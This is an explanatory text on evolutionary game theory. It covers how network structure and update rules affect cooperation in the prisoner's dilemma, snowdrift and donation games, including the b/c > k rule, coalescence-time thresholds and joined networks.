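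Adding still more neighbours eventually destroys cooperation. Szabó and Fáth report simulations by Santos and Pacheco of a one-dimensional lattice with proportional copying, the rule based on payoff gains. Cooperators survived with between 4 and about 64 neighbours, but over a narrower range of T as the number rose. With enough neighbours, each player meets a nearly average mix of the population, so the outcome is the same as in a well-mixed population. Szabó and Tőke saw the same tendency on the square lattice with self-play. With eight neighbours instead of four, the upper threshold was below 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried, compared with about 2 under copy-the-best with simultaneous updating.

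In Flores and colleagues' game, however, more neighbours meant more cooperation on all the two-dimensional lattices when compared at the same r/G. The two results are compatible because the costs differ. A cooperator in that game contributes 1 in total, and at a fixed r/G each neighbour receives the same benefit however many neighbours there are. In a prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator loses something in every game with a defector or, in the weak version, a defector gains T from every neighbouring cooperator. Whether extra neighbours help thus depends on whether the cost of cooperating grows with their number. The pattern in Flores and colleagues' game did not hold on three- and four-dimensional lattices, which have more neighbours but no triangles.

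### What the copying rule changes

The lattices above differ when compared under a single copying rule. Roca and colleagues also compared several rules on each lattice and on random regular networks with the same number of neighbours.

| Copying rule | Prisoner's dilemma, 4 neighbours | Prisoner's dilemma, 6 or 8 neighbours | Snowdrift game, 8 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional copying | Hardly any help | Hardly any help | Fewer cooperators unless T is low |
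| Copy-the-best | Some help, as on a random network | Much help, far more than on a random network | More cooperators unless T is high |
| Best response | None | None | Almost no change |

Two other probabilistic rules gave results similar to those of proportional copying. One was a variant of death-birth replacement in which the old occupant also competes for its site. In the other, players considered all their neighbours at once.

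Under the best-response rule, each player works out which strategy would earn a higher payoff against its current neighbours and switches to it with some probability, rather than copying another player. In a prisoner's dilemma that strategy is always defection, so no arrangement of links can sustain cooperation.

Copy-the-best gives different results from proportional copying because it keeps straight borders straight. A small block with a flat side, three cells by two if players have eight neighbours, can then grow until it fills the lattice, and a large random population almost always contains such a block. Proportional copying makes borders ragged, so flat sides lose their importance. In *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, Hauert (2002) found a similar pattern on lattices with four and eight neighbours. The more random the copying, the closer the results came to those of a well-mixed population,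 and under his most random rule cooperators could hardly persist in the prisoner's dilemma. His runs were short, with only 24 rounds before measurement began. He noted that this tends to overestimate the rarer strategy, which makes the poor result for cooperators more convincing.

*Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) calls the survival of cooperators in the spatial prisoner's dilemma a robust phenomenon, even though the range of payoffs that allows it depends on the update rule. Roca and colleagues list this robustness among the established opinions that their simulations refute. The dispute is mostly about the size of the effect, since a small effect that appears under many rules can count as robust or negligible, depending on what one wants to explain. Doebeli and Hauert also say that cooperators persist only in a rather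 small range of payoffs. A year later, Hauert wrote that the net benefit of mutual cooperation generally has to be more than ten times the cost, which in the donation game means b above 11c.

The copying rule can matter a great deal inside that small range. Hauert (2006), in *Spatial effects in social dilemmas*, ran the same game on the same lattice under three rules. Players had eight neighbours and played in groups of five, and each further contribution to a group was worth 10% less than the one before. Cooperators would have died out in a well-mixed population. On the lattice, about 90% of players cooperated under death-birth replacement, about a third under proportional copying, and about 18% under birth-death replacement, where a player chosen in proportion to its payoff reproduces and its offspring replaces a neighbour.

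Hauert explains the difference between the replacement rules by who competes with whom. Under birth-death replacement, a cooperator and a defector who compete are neighbours, so the cooperator has been helping its rival. Under death-birth replacement, the rivals are both neighbours of an empty site and often have no link to each other, so the cooperator's help goes to its rival less often. Hauert also found that the rule hardly changed the payoffs at which cooperators disappear, so a large difference in the share of cooperators need not mean a large difference in the threshold.

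### When a lattice reduces cooperation

In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Clearing it costs c, and getting home is worth b to each. If both shovel, they share the cost and each gets b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither does, both get nothing. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other does.

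With b = 3 and c = 2, two cooperators get 2 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 3. In a well-mixed population where a fraction x cooperate, a cooperator earns 1 + x on average and a defector earns 3x. The two do equally well when x = 1 − c/(2b − c), which is one half here. Each strategy spreads when it is rare, so cooperation survives without any network.

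In 2004 Hauert and Doebeli found that a lattice usually reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game. According to Doebeli and Hauert's summary, the lattice increased cooperation only when the cost was small compared with the benefit. At moderate costs it had fewer cooperators than a well-mixed population, and at high costs it had none, although a well-mixed population would still have had some.

In the snowdrift game, cooperators form thin, branching clusters with long borders, where defectors find plenty of cooperators to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive in compact blocks. With b = 3 and c = 2 again, on a lattice with four neighbours, a lone cooperator among defectors earns 1 from each neighbour, 4 in all, while each defector beside it earns 3, so cooperation spreads from a single player. If the players to its north and east become cooperators, each earns 2 from the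 original cooperator and 1 from each of three defectors, which makes 5. The defector in the corner between them touches both and earns 6, so it has no reason to copy them, and they may copy it. Cooperators can extend a line outwards, where the defectors ahead earn only 3, but they have trouble filling in the corners.

In one case from Hauert's 2006 simulations, half of a well-mixed population would have cooperated, but only about a third did on the lattice under proportional copying. Groups on the lattice were more evenly mixed than random draws would produce, so cooperators met each other less often than they would by chance. In this game, fixed neighbours can therefore make similar players less likely to meet.

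Payoffs only partly explain the different results, as Roca and colleagues pointed out. The weak prisoner's dilemma lies on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift games, and the equilibria do not change abruptly there, so a sudden reversal in how clusters behave would be strange. The famous studies also used different copying rules, with copy-the-best in Nowak and May's and proportional copying in Hauert and Doebeli's. Killingback and Doebeli had earlier used copy-the-best in a game equivalent to snowdrift and found that a lattice promotes cooperation.

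Roca and colleagues then ran both rules on a lattice with eight neighbours and rescaled the snowdrift payoffs so that mutual cooperation earns 1. Under both rules, the lattice raised cooperation at low T and lowered it at high T, with the switch at T ≈ 1.15 under proportional copying and about 1.7 under copy-the-best. The example with b = 3 and c = 2 has T = 1.5 on this scale, so the same lattice would reduce cooperation under proportional copying and increase it under copy-the-best. Death-birth replacement also helps cooperators here. In Hauert's simulations, it almost eliminated the harm that the lattice did in snowdrift games.

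## The b/c > k rule for networks where everyone has the same number of ties

Lattice simulations give a different threshold for almost every combination of lattice, copying rule and noise level. For the donation game, Ohtsuki and colleagues found a condition that depends on one feature of the network. Under death-birth replacement and weak selection, a large network in which every player has k neighbours favours cooperation when

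b/c > k.

A cooperator's total cost is ck, so the rule requires the benefit to one neighbour to be greater than the cost of helping all of them. With four neighbours b must be more than 4c, and with ten more than 10c, so cooperation does best when players have few ties. "Favours" again means that a single cooperator's fixation probability is above 1/N. When the condition holds, a single defector's fixation probability is also below 1/N.

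### A ring of players

The rule is easiest to check on a large ring, where k = 2. Offspring land next to their parents, so one cooperator's descendants always form an unbroken block that can grow or shrink only at its ends.

If the defector just outside the block dies, its neighbours are the last cooperator in the block, which earns b − 2c, and the next defector, which earns nothing. The cooperator is more likely to fill the site if b > 2c. If the last cooperator dies instead, its neighbours are the cooperator behind it, which earns 2b − 2c, and the defector in front, which earns b. Again, the cooperator is more likely to fill the site if b > 2c. The block therefore tends to grow whenever b/c is above 2.

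The earlier argument that cooperators on a chain always lose ground doesn't apply under death-birth replacement. It compares a cooperator at the border with the defector it touches, but under this rule those two never compete, because on a ring they have no neighbour in common.

### Pair approximation

On most other networks, a cooperator's descendants break up into many clusters of different shapes, with too many possible arrangements to track. Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, an established method that tracks only the fraction of cooperators x and the probability q that a cooperator's neighbour is also a cooperator. It assumes that a player's strategy depends on more distant players only through the neighbour in between.

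Weak selection makes the calculation manageable because x changes much more slowly than q. When payoffs barely affect reproduction, cooperators and defectors reproduce at almost the same rate, so x has only a slight tendency to rise or fall. But each birth places a player beside a parent with the same strategy, whatever the payoffs are, so players with the same strategy quickly cluster. By the time selection has changed x noticeably, q has settled at a value that depends on x.

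That value can be found by counting neighbours. A newborn cooperator has one neighbour, its parent, that certainly cooperates. Its other k − 1 neighbours are two steps away from the parent, and each of them cooperates with some probability p. The newborn therefore has 1 + (k − 1)p cooperating neighbours on average. A cooperator that dies had kq of them on average. Once the local arrangement has settled, these two numbers must be equal, and solving for q gives

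q = x(k − 2)/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1).

With k = 4 and x = 0.1, q is 0.4, so a cooperator's neighbour is four times as likely to cooperate as a randomly chosen player. Here p is 0.2, and both counts come to 1.6. A defector's neighbour cooperates with probability 0.067.

The difference between 0.4 and 0.067 is one third, and in general it is 1/(k − 1), whatever the value of x. Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors on average when b/(k − 1) > c, or b/c > k − 1, which is 3 in the example. But selection favours cooperators only when b/c exceeds 4, because under death-birth replacement only the neighbours of an empty site compete to fill it. When b/c is 3.5, cooperators have the higher average payoff and selection still works against them.

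Consider a cooperator and a defector competing for such a site. Both were neighbours of the dead player and received the same help from it, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Among its three other neighbours, the cooperator has 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 cooperators on average, and the defector has 3 × 0.067 = 0.2. The cooperator gains b from this one extra cooperating neighbour and loses 4c by helping its own four neighbours, so it has the higher payoff if b > 4c. For any k, the cooperator has (k − 1) × 1/(k − 1) = 1 extra cooperating neighbour on average, which gives b > kc.

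The one extra neighbour does not depend on x, so cooperators have the same advantage when rare as when common. *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) expresses this as an equation for the whole population. The rate of change of x is proportional to −c x(1 − x) in a well-mixed population and to (b − kc) x(1 − x) on a network with death-birth replacement. In this equation, cooperators take over if b/c is above k and disappear if it is below k, and the two strategies never settle into a stable mixture.

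The equation leaves out chance, which decides whether a single cooperator's strategy spreads or dies out. When Ohtsuki and colleagues included it, they obtained a fixation probability of about 1/N + w(b − kc)/2 for a large population of size N, where w is the strength of selection. Pair approximation is still used for harder cases. *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) applies it to games with three strategies.

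### Why the benefit can cancel

The threshold depends heavily on how players replace or copy one another.

| Update rule | Large network | N = 100, k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | b/c > k | b/c > 4.26 |
| Imitation | b/c > k + 2 | b/c > 6.56 |
| Birth-death | Never favours cooperation | Never |
| Pairwise comparison | Never favours cooperation | Never |

Under birth-death replacement, where a player's offspring replaces a neighbour, the border between cooperators and defectors on a ring moves only if the cooperator at the border replaces the defector next to it, or that defector replaces the cooperator. The cooperator earns b − 2c and the defector earns b, so the defector earns 2c more however large b is.

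The same thing happens on networks with more neighbours. In the example with k = 4 and x = 0.1, a cooperator receives help from 1.6 neighbours on average. Each of its neighbours also receives help from 1.6 cooperators on average: the cooperator itself, plus 0.2 for each of the other three neighbours. The benefits are equal, but the cooperator pays 4c, while its neighbours pay 1.6c on average because only 40% of them cooperate. A cooperator that competes with its own neighbours therefore has a payoff 2.4c lower than their average.

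Under death-birth replacement, a cooperator competes with players two steps away. *Games on graphs* (Allen and Nowak, 2014) proved that selection favours cooperation under this rule if a cooperator earns more, on average, than the player at the end of a random two-step walk from it. The walk returns to the cooperator itself with probability 1/k. In the example, the player at the end of the walk receives help from 1.0 cooperators on average and loses 1.6c by helping others. The cooperator therefore earns 0.6b − 2.4c more, which is positive if b > 4c.

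Imitation lies between the two. The old occupant also competes for its site, so a cooperator competes partly with its neighbours and partly with players two steps away. With k = 4, the neighbours have a weight of one third and those two steps away have two thirds. The advantage becomes 0.4b − 2.4c, so b/c must exceed 6.

Ohtsuki and Nowak showed that, under weak selection, pairwise comparison (the usual update rule in lattice simulations) gives the same equation as birth-death replacement, except for the speed of change.

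Biologists recognised a problem from kin selection theory in these results. Under that theory, a gene for helping can spread if the recipients are likely to carry it too. Hamilton's rule gives the condition as b/c > 1/r, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient. When offspring stay near their parents, neighbours are relatives, which makes helping them worthwhile. But neighbours also compete for space, so helping one relative reproduce may push out another.

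In 2007 Taylor, Day and Wild, in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, calculated the net effect of helping for a large class of symmetric networks. They added up the effects of an act of help on everybody's reproduction, weighting each by relatedness to the helper. Under birth-death replacement, the helped player's extra offspring displace its own neighbours, including the helper. The total effect is −b − c(N − 1), exactly as in a population with no structure, so neither the shape of the network nor the choice of partners matters. Under death-birth replacement, the extra offspring displace neighbours of the helped player's neighbours. These players are no more closely related to the helper than the helped player is, so their losses need not cancel the benefit.

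Grafen, in *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network*, followed each gain and loss on the ring. Near the helper on a large ring, relatedness falls by the same small amount, d, with each step. Under birth-death replacement, the helper raises each of its two neighbours' expected number of offspring by b. Half of these offspring land on the helper, which loses b in total, and half land on the players two steps away, which lose b/2 each. Weighted by relatedness, the sum is

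2b(1 − d) − b − b(1 − 2d) = 0.

Under death-birth replacement on a ring, half of the benefit has no effect. If the helper dies, its two neighbours compete for the site, and because it helped both equally, its help does not change their chances. The help makes a difference only when the player on a neighbour's far side dies. So b counts for half as much as c, and the condition is b/2 > c.

Ohtsuki and colleagues noted that their rule resembles Hamilton's, with 1/k in place of relatedness. Grafen agreed that kin selection explains the result but rejected the reading of 1/k as relatedness. On a ring of 100 players, his formula gives a relatedness between neighbours of 95/101, or 0.94, while 1/k is 0.5. The 0.5 comes from the wasted help. He also thought the model too special to have great biological significance on its own, since changing who dies first removes the effect.

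According to Allen and Nowak, local competition does not fully explain why cooperation fails under birth-death replacement. If cooperation failed only because players help and compete with the same neighbours, it should do better when players help along one network and replace each other along another, but they proved that it does not. In their account, cooperation fails because a cooperator's direct competitors receive, on average, slightly more help than the cooperator does. This difference disappears in a very large population, as in the example where both received help from 1.6 cooperators.

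### Finite populations

The rule b/c > k assumes that N is much larger than k. For a population of any size, the condition under death-birth replacement is

b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With N = 100 and k = 4, the formula gives a threshold of 98/23, or about 4.26. Taylor and colleagues derived the formula for their symmetric networks and gave two examples with k = 3. The threshold is 3.4 on a network of 36 players made of two linked rings, close to the simple rule's 3, but it is 6 on a similar network of 10 players.

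The threshold rises steeply as players acquire more neighbours. With N = 100, it is 12.25 at k = 10, 49 at k = 25 and 196 at k = 40. When k reaches N/2, the rule's denominator is zero, and no benefit is large enough. Chen (2011), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, derived a formula for the fixation probability in which the benefit is multiplied by N/k − 2. This factor is zero at k = N/2, so the benefit has no influence on whether cooperators take over. When k is above N/2, the factor is negative, and a larger benefit makes cooperators less likely to take over. In a complete network, the extreme case, a cooperator helps everyone except itself, so each defector receives a little more help than each cooperator.

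Chen's formula also shows how small the effect can be. With N = 100, k = 4, b = 6, c = 1 and w = 0.001, a single cooperator has a 1.08% chance of taking over, compared with 1% if payoffs had no influence.

Chen proved that the finite-population thresholds, for both death-birth replacement and imitation, hold on every connected network in which all players have the same number of neighbours. The proof treats weak selection as a small disturbance of copying unaffected by payoffs and uses coalescence times, the times at which lines of descent traced backwards meet. It settled a doubt about the original derivation, which relied on pair approximation. That method is exact only on infinite networks without closed loops, and triangles break its assumption that distant players matter only through the neighbour in between. Chen's thresholds do not depend on triangles, so the triangular lattice and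 a random regular network with k = 6 have the same threshold when N is the same. At low noise, however, triangles can determine whether cooperators survive on a lattice.

The result applies to any number of cooperators, provided that they start in random positions. *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that the threshold can change if somebody chooses the positions. Two adjacent cooperators have a lower threshold than a single cooperator, while cooperators spread at least three steps apart have a higher one. On one small network in the paper, selection can never favour a single cooperator, but one particular group of cooperators has a threshold of 42. On another, the threshold is 28 for a single cooperator but becomes infinite when more cooperators are added in certain positions. In large networks, the threshold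 approaches k for every starting arrangement. Under birth-death replacement, selection does not favour cooperators from any starting arrangement.

### How well the rule matched simulations

Ohtsuki and colleagues tested b/c > k on rings, lattices, random regular networks, random networks and scale-free networks, with average degrees from 2 to 10. They used populations of 100 and 500, set w = 0.01, and estimated each fixation probability from a million runs.

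The simulated thresholds were close to k but tended to be higher, so the researchers called b/c > k necessary but not sufficient. The gap was smaller with 500 players than with 100. On networks with equal degrees, the finite-population formula accounts for this. At k = 10, it gives a threshold of 12.25 for 100 players and about 10.4 for 500.

Taylor and colleagues tested the finite formula more directly on symmetric networks with k = 3 and 6 to 20 players, where it differs most from the simple rule. They varied b/c from 1 to 10 and ran 10,000 simulations for each combination. The formula accurately predicted whether a cooperator did better or worse than chance. The cost of cooperating was 0.1, compared with a baseline fitness of 1, so the formula holds up when selection is somewhat stronger than the mathematics assumes.

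The fit was worst on random and scale-free networks with an average degree of 10. For these networks, k in the rule is the average degree, but Ohtsuki and colleagues pointed out that their derivation assumes equal degrees. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, say that using the average seems to work as long as degrees do not vary too much. They also give an example where it fails completely, a star in which one central player is linked to all the others, who have no other links. The average degree is just under 2, so the rule would put the b/c threshold near 2, but an exact calculation shows that death-birth replacement on a star never favours cooperation in the donation game.

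### Why lattice simulations give different answers

Under weak selection, pairwise comparison never favours cooperation. In simulations with the same copying rule, however, cooperators survive on the square lattice up to T = 1.0728 when the noise K is 0.4. The results differ because K = 0.4 is far from weak selection. In Ohtsuki and Nowak's version of the Fermi formula, the selection strength w is 1/K, so K = 0.4 corresponds to w = 2.5, while the theory requires w to be close to zero. As the noise grows, the simulated threshold falls towards T = 1, which agrees with the theory.

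Strong selection can also make cooperation easier than weak-selection theory suggests. For a large ring with death-birth replacement and fitness equal to payoff, Allen and Nowak give R(R + S) > P(P + T) as the condition for cooperators to be favoured over defectors. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, R = 1 and S = P = 0, so the condition holds for every T. Under weak selection, cooperators on the same ring are favoured only if T < 3.

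The choice of game matters as well. The donation game has the convenient property that a cooperator's advantage or disadvantage does not depend on x, which is why the theory predicts that one strategy will take over. Other prisoner's dilemmas behave differently. Ohtsuki and Nowak's equation handles them by adjusting two payoffs and then treating the population as if it were well mixed. Under death-birth replacement, S rises and T falls by the same amount,

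[(k + 1)(R − P) + S − T] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

For the weak prisoner's dilemma with k = 4 and T = 1.7, this amount is 0.33. A cooperator then gets 0.33 from a defector instead of 0, and a defector gets 1.37 from a cooperator instead of 1.7. Two defectors still get 0 each and two cooperators still get 1 each, so each strategy does better when it is rare, and the two balance at x = 0.47. Ohtsuki and Nowak give a similar example with R = 5, S = 0, T = 8 and P = 1 on a network with k = 3, where half of the players end up cooperating. With R = 15, S = 0, T = 16 and P = 8, cooperators take over only if they start with more than five sevenths of the population.

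In the lattice simulations by Wang and colleagues, which also used T = 1.7 and death-birth replacement, cooperators and defectors coexisted only under the stronger of two strengths of selection. If each player had four neighbours, the adjusted payoffs imply coexistence, though only roughly, because the equation ignores the loops in a lattice. Under weaker selection, random fluctuations overwhelmed the tendency towards a mixture. Theorists avoid this problem by asking which strategy is more likely to take over in the end, which is still a meaningful question when no mixture lasts.

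Differences between copying rules also explain part of the dispute over the snowdrift game. According to Ohtsuki and Nowak, weak selection under death-birth replacement or imitation always produces more cooperators on a network than in a well-mixed population. Under birth-death replacement or pairwise comparison, this holds only if b/c is above 3/2. Hauert and Doebeli, who found that a lattice often reduces cooperation in this game, used a rule of the second kind. They did not simulate weak selection, so their result agrees with this prediction only qualitatively.

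The threshold can also depend on how success is defined for a rare cooperator. Van Baalen and Rand earlier studied a model with empty sites and asked whether a few cooperators among many defectors would increase in number. Ohtsuki and colleagues use this work to derive the condition b/c > k²/(k − 1) when players do not migrate. With k = 4, the threshold is 5.33 instead of 4. They attribute the difference to the criterion, because a fixation probability also covers what happens after the first few births, until the last defector disappears. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the criterion.

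## Exact thresholds for any network

The b/c > k rule assumes that all players have the same number of neighbours, which is rarely true outside a lattice. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the threshold for every network, provided that selection is weak. Their main result again concerns the donation game with death-birth replacement, but each player's payoff is averaged over its neighbours rather than summed. Averaging only rescales the strength of selection if everyone has the same number of neighbours, but on an uneven network it also prevents players with many neighbours from earning more simply by playing more games.

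### Tracing strategies backwards

Under weak selection, the threshold depends on how cooperators and defectors would be arranged if payoffs had no influence. In that case, a random neighbour's offspring replaces each player who dies. Each player therefore inherited its strategy from a random neighbour, which inherited it from one of its own neighbours, and so on, so tracing a player's ancestors backwards gives a random walk on the network.

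Traced backwards in time, two players' lines of ancestors are random walks. Once the walks meet, the players have a common ancestor, so they must have the same strategy. The expected number of steps before the walks meet is the coalescence time, τ. If one cooperator starts at a random place among defectors and payoffs have no influence, τ is also the expected total time during which the two players have different strategies.

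Finding τ requires one equation for each pair of players. At each step, one of the two walkers, chosen with equal probability, moves to a random neighbour. If the walkers are in the same place, their coalescence time is zero. Otherwise, it is 1 plus the average coalescence time from the positions they could be in after one step.

The threshold uses t₁, t₂ and t₃, the average coalescence times between the players at the start and end of random walks of one, two and three steps, respectively. Each walk starts at a player chosen with probability proportional to its number of neighbours, and it may backtrack.

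The calculation again compares a cooperator's payoff with that of a competitor two steps away. Let T be the expected time until one strategy takes over. A cooperator pays c throughout T, and a neighbour helps it for a time T − t₁. The competitor cooperates, and so pays c, for a time T − t₂. The competitor's neighbours are three steps from the cooperator and help for a time T − t₃. Selection favours cooperation if

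−cT + b(T − t₁) > −c(T − t₂) + b(T − t₃).

T cancels, which leaves b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂. If t₃ is larger than t₁, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is

t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

### Four players in a row

The smallest network on which this rule can favour cooperation is a row of four players, 1–2–3–4, where the players at the ends have one neighbour each and the others have two.

Suppose that the walkers are at players 1 and 2. If the walker at 1 moves, it must go to 2, and they meet. If the walker at 2 moves, it goes to 1, and they meet, or to 3, and they don't. Only the last of these moves, which has a probability of one quarter, keeps them apart. The same reasoning for the other pairs gives

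- τ₁₂ = 1 + τ₁₃/4
- τ₂₃ = 1 + τ₁₃/2
- τ₁₄ = 1 + τ₁₃
- τ₁₃ = 1 + τ₁₂/4 + τ₁₄/4 + τ₂₃/2

The solution is τ₁₂ = 15/7, τ₂₃ = 23/7, τ₁₃ = 32/7 and τ₁₄ = 39/7. By symmetry, τ₃₄ equals τ₁₂ and τ₂₄ equals τ₁₃.

A one-step walk is equally likely to follow each of the three links, so t₁ is the average of 15/7, 23/7 and 15/7, which is 53/21. A two-step walk returns to its start two thirds of the time and otherwise ends two places away, so t₂ = (1/3) × (32/7) = 32/21. A three-step walk connects an end player with its neighbour half the time, the two middle players 5/12 of the time and the two end players 1/12 of the time, so t₃ = 61/21. The threshold is t₂/(t₃ − t₁) = 32/(61 − 53) = 4.

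Cooperators therefore need b > 4c, although the players have only 1.5 neighbours on average. The fixation probability of a single cooperator is

1/N + w[b(t₃ − t₁) − ct₂]/(2N),

where w is the strength of selection. In this network it equals 1/4 + w(b − 4c)/21. With b = 6, c = 1 and w = 0.01, the cooperator has a 25.1% chance of taking over instead of 25%.

### Networks that never favour cooperation

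If t₃ equals t₁, the benefit has no effect, so no value of b is large enough to favor cooperation. This is why cooperation fails on a star. A random walk on a star alternates between the hub and the leaves, so one-step and three-step walks both connect the hub and a leaf.

If t₃ is smaller than t₁, the threshold is negative. Selection then never favours cooperation but can favour spite, giving up payoff to harm another player. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold on a complete network, where all players meet one another, as −(N − 1). With ten players, selection therefore favours giving up 1 unit of payoff to make each partner lose more than 9.

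Allen and colleagues calculated the threshold for every connected network of up to seven players:

| Players | Networks | Positive threshold | Infinite threshold | Negative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| 6 | 112 | 43 | 4 | 65 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 | 3 | 450 |

They also generated 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players, of which 71% had a positive threshold. Every positive threshold was higher than the average number of neighbours, and cooperation became harder as that average rose. But two networks can have different thresholds even if their players have the same numbers of neighbours, for example 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 in a network of six. In simulations, the formula remained accurate when cooperating reduced a player's fitness by up to 2.5%.

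The ranking of networks also depends on how often each player updates. According to *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* (2024), scale-free networks have a higher threshold than lattices if everyone updates equally often. The order reverses if a player with k neighbours updates at a rate proportional to 1/k.

### Strong ties between pairs

Allen and colleagues also allowed ties to differ in strength. A stronger tie means that two players interact more often and are more likely to replace each other. Suppose that each player has one close partner, with a tie of strength s, and k other neighbours, with ties of strength 1. On a large network, the threshold is

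(s + k)² / (s² + k).

With k = 4, the threshold is 5 if all ties are equal, 1.88 if s = 10, and 1.08 if s = 100. Partners who mostly replace each other usually have the same strategy, so most of a cooperator's help goes to another cooperator. As s grows, the threshold approaches 1, and selection favours almost any cooperation that produces a net benefit.

Even a complete network can favour cooperation if each player has one close partner. Suppose 100 players are paired, and the tie between partners is s times as strong as any other tie. Cooperation can be favoured only if s is above 12. The benefit-to-cost ratio must then exceed about 62 at s = 20, and about 4.1 at s = 100.

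How researchers define a tie matters when they apply these results to real populations. Allen and colleagues examined records of which Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses associated with one another. When they counted every association equally, both networks were so dense that they behaved like well-mixed populations. When they gave much more weight to preferred companions, both could favour cooperation.

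### The effective degree

The calculation is simpler in isothermal networks, where the strengths of each player's ties add up to the same total. Everyone in such a network spends the same amount of time interacting, but some players divide it among many partners and others among a few.

Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, calculate each player's effective number of neighbours by squaring the share of time it spends with each partner, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the sum. A player that spends half its time with one partner and a quarter with each of two others has 1/(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16), or about 2.7, effective neighbours. If a player divides its time equally, the result is its ordinary number of neighbours.

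The effective degree of the network, κ, is a weighted harmonic mean of these numbers. Each player's weight is the expected time for two random walks starting from that player to meet again. Under death-birth replacement, κ takes the place of k in the earlier rule. The threshold is (N − 2)/(N/κ − 2), or κ if the network is large.

A harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest values, so selection can still favour cooperation when some players have very many partners. Suppose that half of a large population lives on a ring and the other half on a complete network, with very weak ties between the two halves. Players on the ring have two neighbours and the others have almost infinitely many. The harmonic mean of 2 and infinity is 4, so selection favours cooperation in the whole population if b/c is above 4.

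The same work shows that cooperation can succeed under update rules in which payoffs affect the second step, when the neighbours of one player compete to reproduce or to avoid replacement. If payoffs affect only the first step, when players from the whole population compete, the condition for cooperation on an isothermal network is the same as in a well-mixed population.

### Joining networks that block cooperation

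The row of four players is also two stars, with one leaf each, joined at their hubs. With two leaves per star, the threshold falls from 4 to 3.3, and with ten it is 2.7. It approaches 5/2 as the stars grow, although a single star never favours cooperation.

In a single star, only leaves compete to replace the hub. They have all received the same help from it, so a cooperating leaf is c worse off than a defecting one. Suppose instead that a large star of cooperators is joined to a large star of defectors. If the defecting hub dies, the cooperating hub, which earns about b − c, competes with leaves that earn nothing. If the cooperating hub dies, the defecting hub, which earns almost nothing, competes with leaves that earn b − c. Cooperation therefore spreads from star to star more easily than defection does.

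The low threshold can make the stars look more helpful to cooperation than they are. Take two joined stars with 102 players in total, and let b = 6, c = 1 and w = 0.001. A single cooperator's chance of taking over is only 0.3% higher, in relative terms, than the neutral 1/102. If all 102 players instead have three neighbours each, the chance is 4.6% above neutral, even though the threshold is 3.1 rather than 2.5. On the stars, t₂ is about 5 steps, compared with 100 on the other network, so competing players seldom differ long enough for payoffs to matter. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019), which compares two networks of 50 players, also concludes that the threshold alone does not show how much a network helps cooperation.

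Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018), in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation*, studied many other combinations. Some of them join groups of n players in which everybody is linked to everybody else:

| How the groups are joined | Threshold for large n | With n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, one direct link | n² | 10,000 |
| Two groups, one player in between | 2n²/5 | 4,000 |
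| Two groups, a chain of two players in between | 4n | 400 |
| Four groups, all linked to one central player | 2n | 200 |

All these networks can favour cooperation, but some would need a benefit thousands of times the cost, which is hardly realistic. Fotouhi and colleagues accept that even a threshold proportional to n may be too high in very large networks. Joining stars is far more effective. If the hubs of m large stars form a ring, the threshold is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2), which falls from 5/2 with two stars to nearly 3/2 with many.

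Irregular networks gave similar results. In one example, a few links joined four random networks. Separately, three favoured spite and the fourth had a threshold of about 43, but the combined network had a threshold of about 14. Fotouhi and colleagues also split four real friendship networks, including those of a karate club and a high school, into communities. Each whole network was more favourable to cooperation than its separate communities. However, joining two networks that already favoured cooperation sometimes raised the threshold.

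### Goods with a fixed cost

A person who cleans a park does the work once, however many neighbours enjoy it, whereas a cooperator in the donation game gives something up for each neighbour. *Social goods dilemmas in heterogeneous societies* (McAvoy, Allen and Nowak, 2019) extended the theory to goods like the clean park. Producers of a good replace cooperators in the model, and payoffs are totalled rather than averaged.

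When everyone has the same number of neighbours, the different kinds of goods are equivalent after b and c are rescaled. On uneven networks they are not. McAvoy and colleagues calculated thresholds for a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers, using imitation as the update rule:

| Kind of good | A producer with k neighbours pays | Each neighbour gets | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
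| Separate help for each neighbour | ck | b | 7.21 |
| One contribution, divided among neighbours | c | b/k | 2.57 |
| One contribution, enjoyed in full by each | c | b | 0.85 |

A fixed cost makes production easier to sustain, but it can leave some people worse off. If each contribution is divided among co-authors, a scientist whose only co-author has 30 others receives b/31 at a cost of c. When b/c is at the threshold of 2.57, 75 of the 379 scientists would be better off if nobody produced. Everyone gains only if b/c is at least 34. If producers instead help each neighbour separately, production never spreads at the expense of the poorest.

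Cooperation can leave wealth very unequal. Consider a star with 499 leaves, where each producer bears a cost c = 1 to provide a benefit b = 2, divided equally among its neighbours. If everybody produces, the hub earns 997 and each leaf loses almost 1, so the hub holds nearly twice the population's total wealth of 500.

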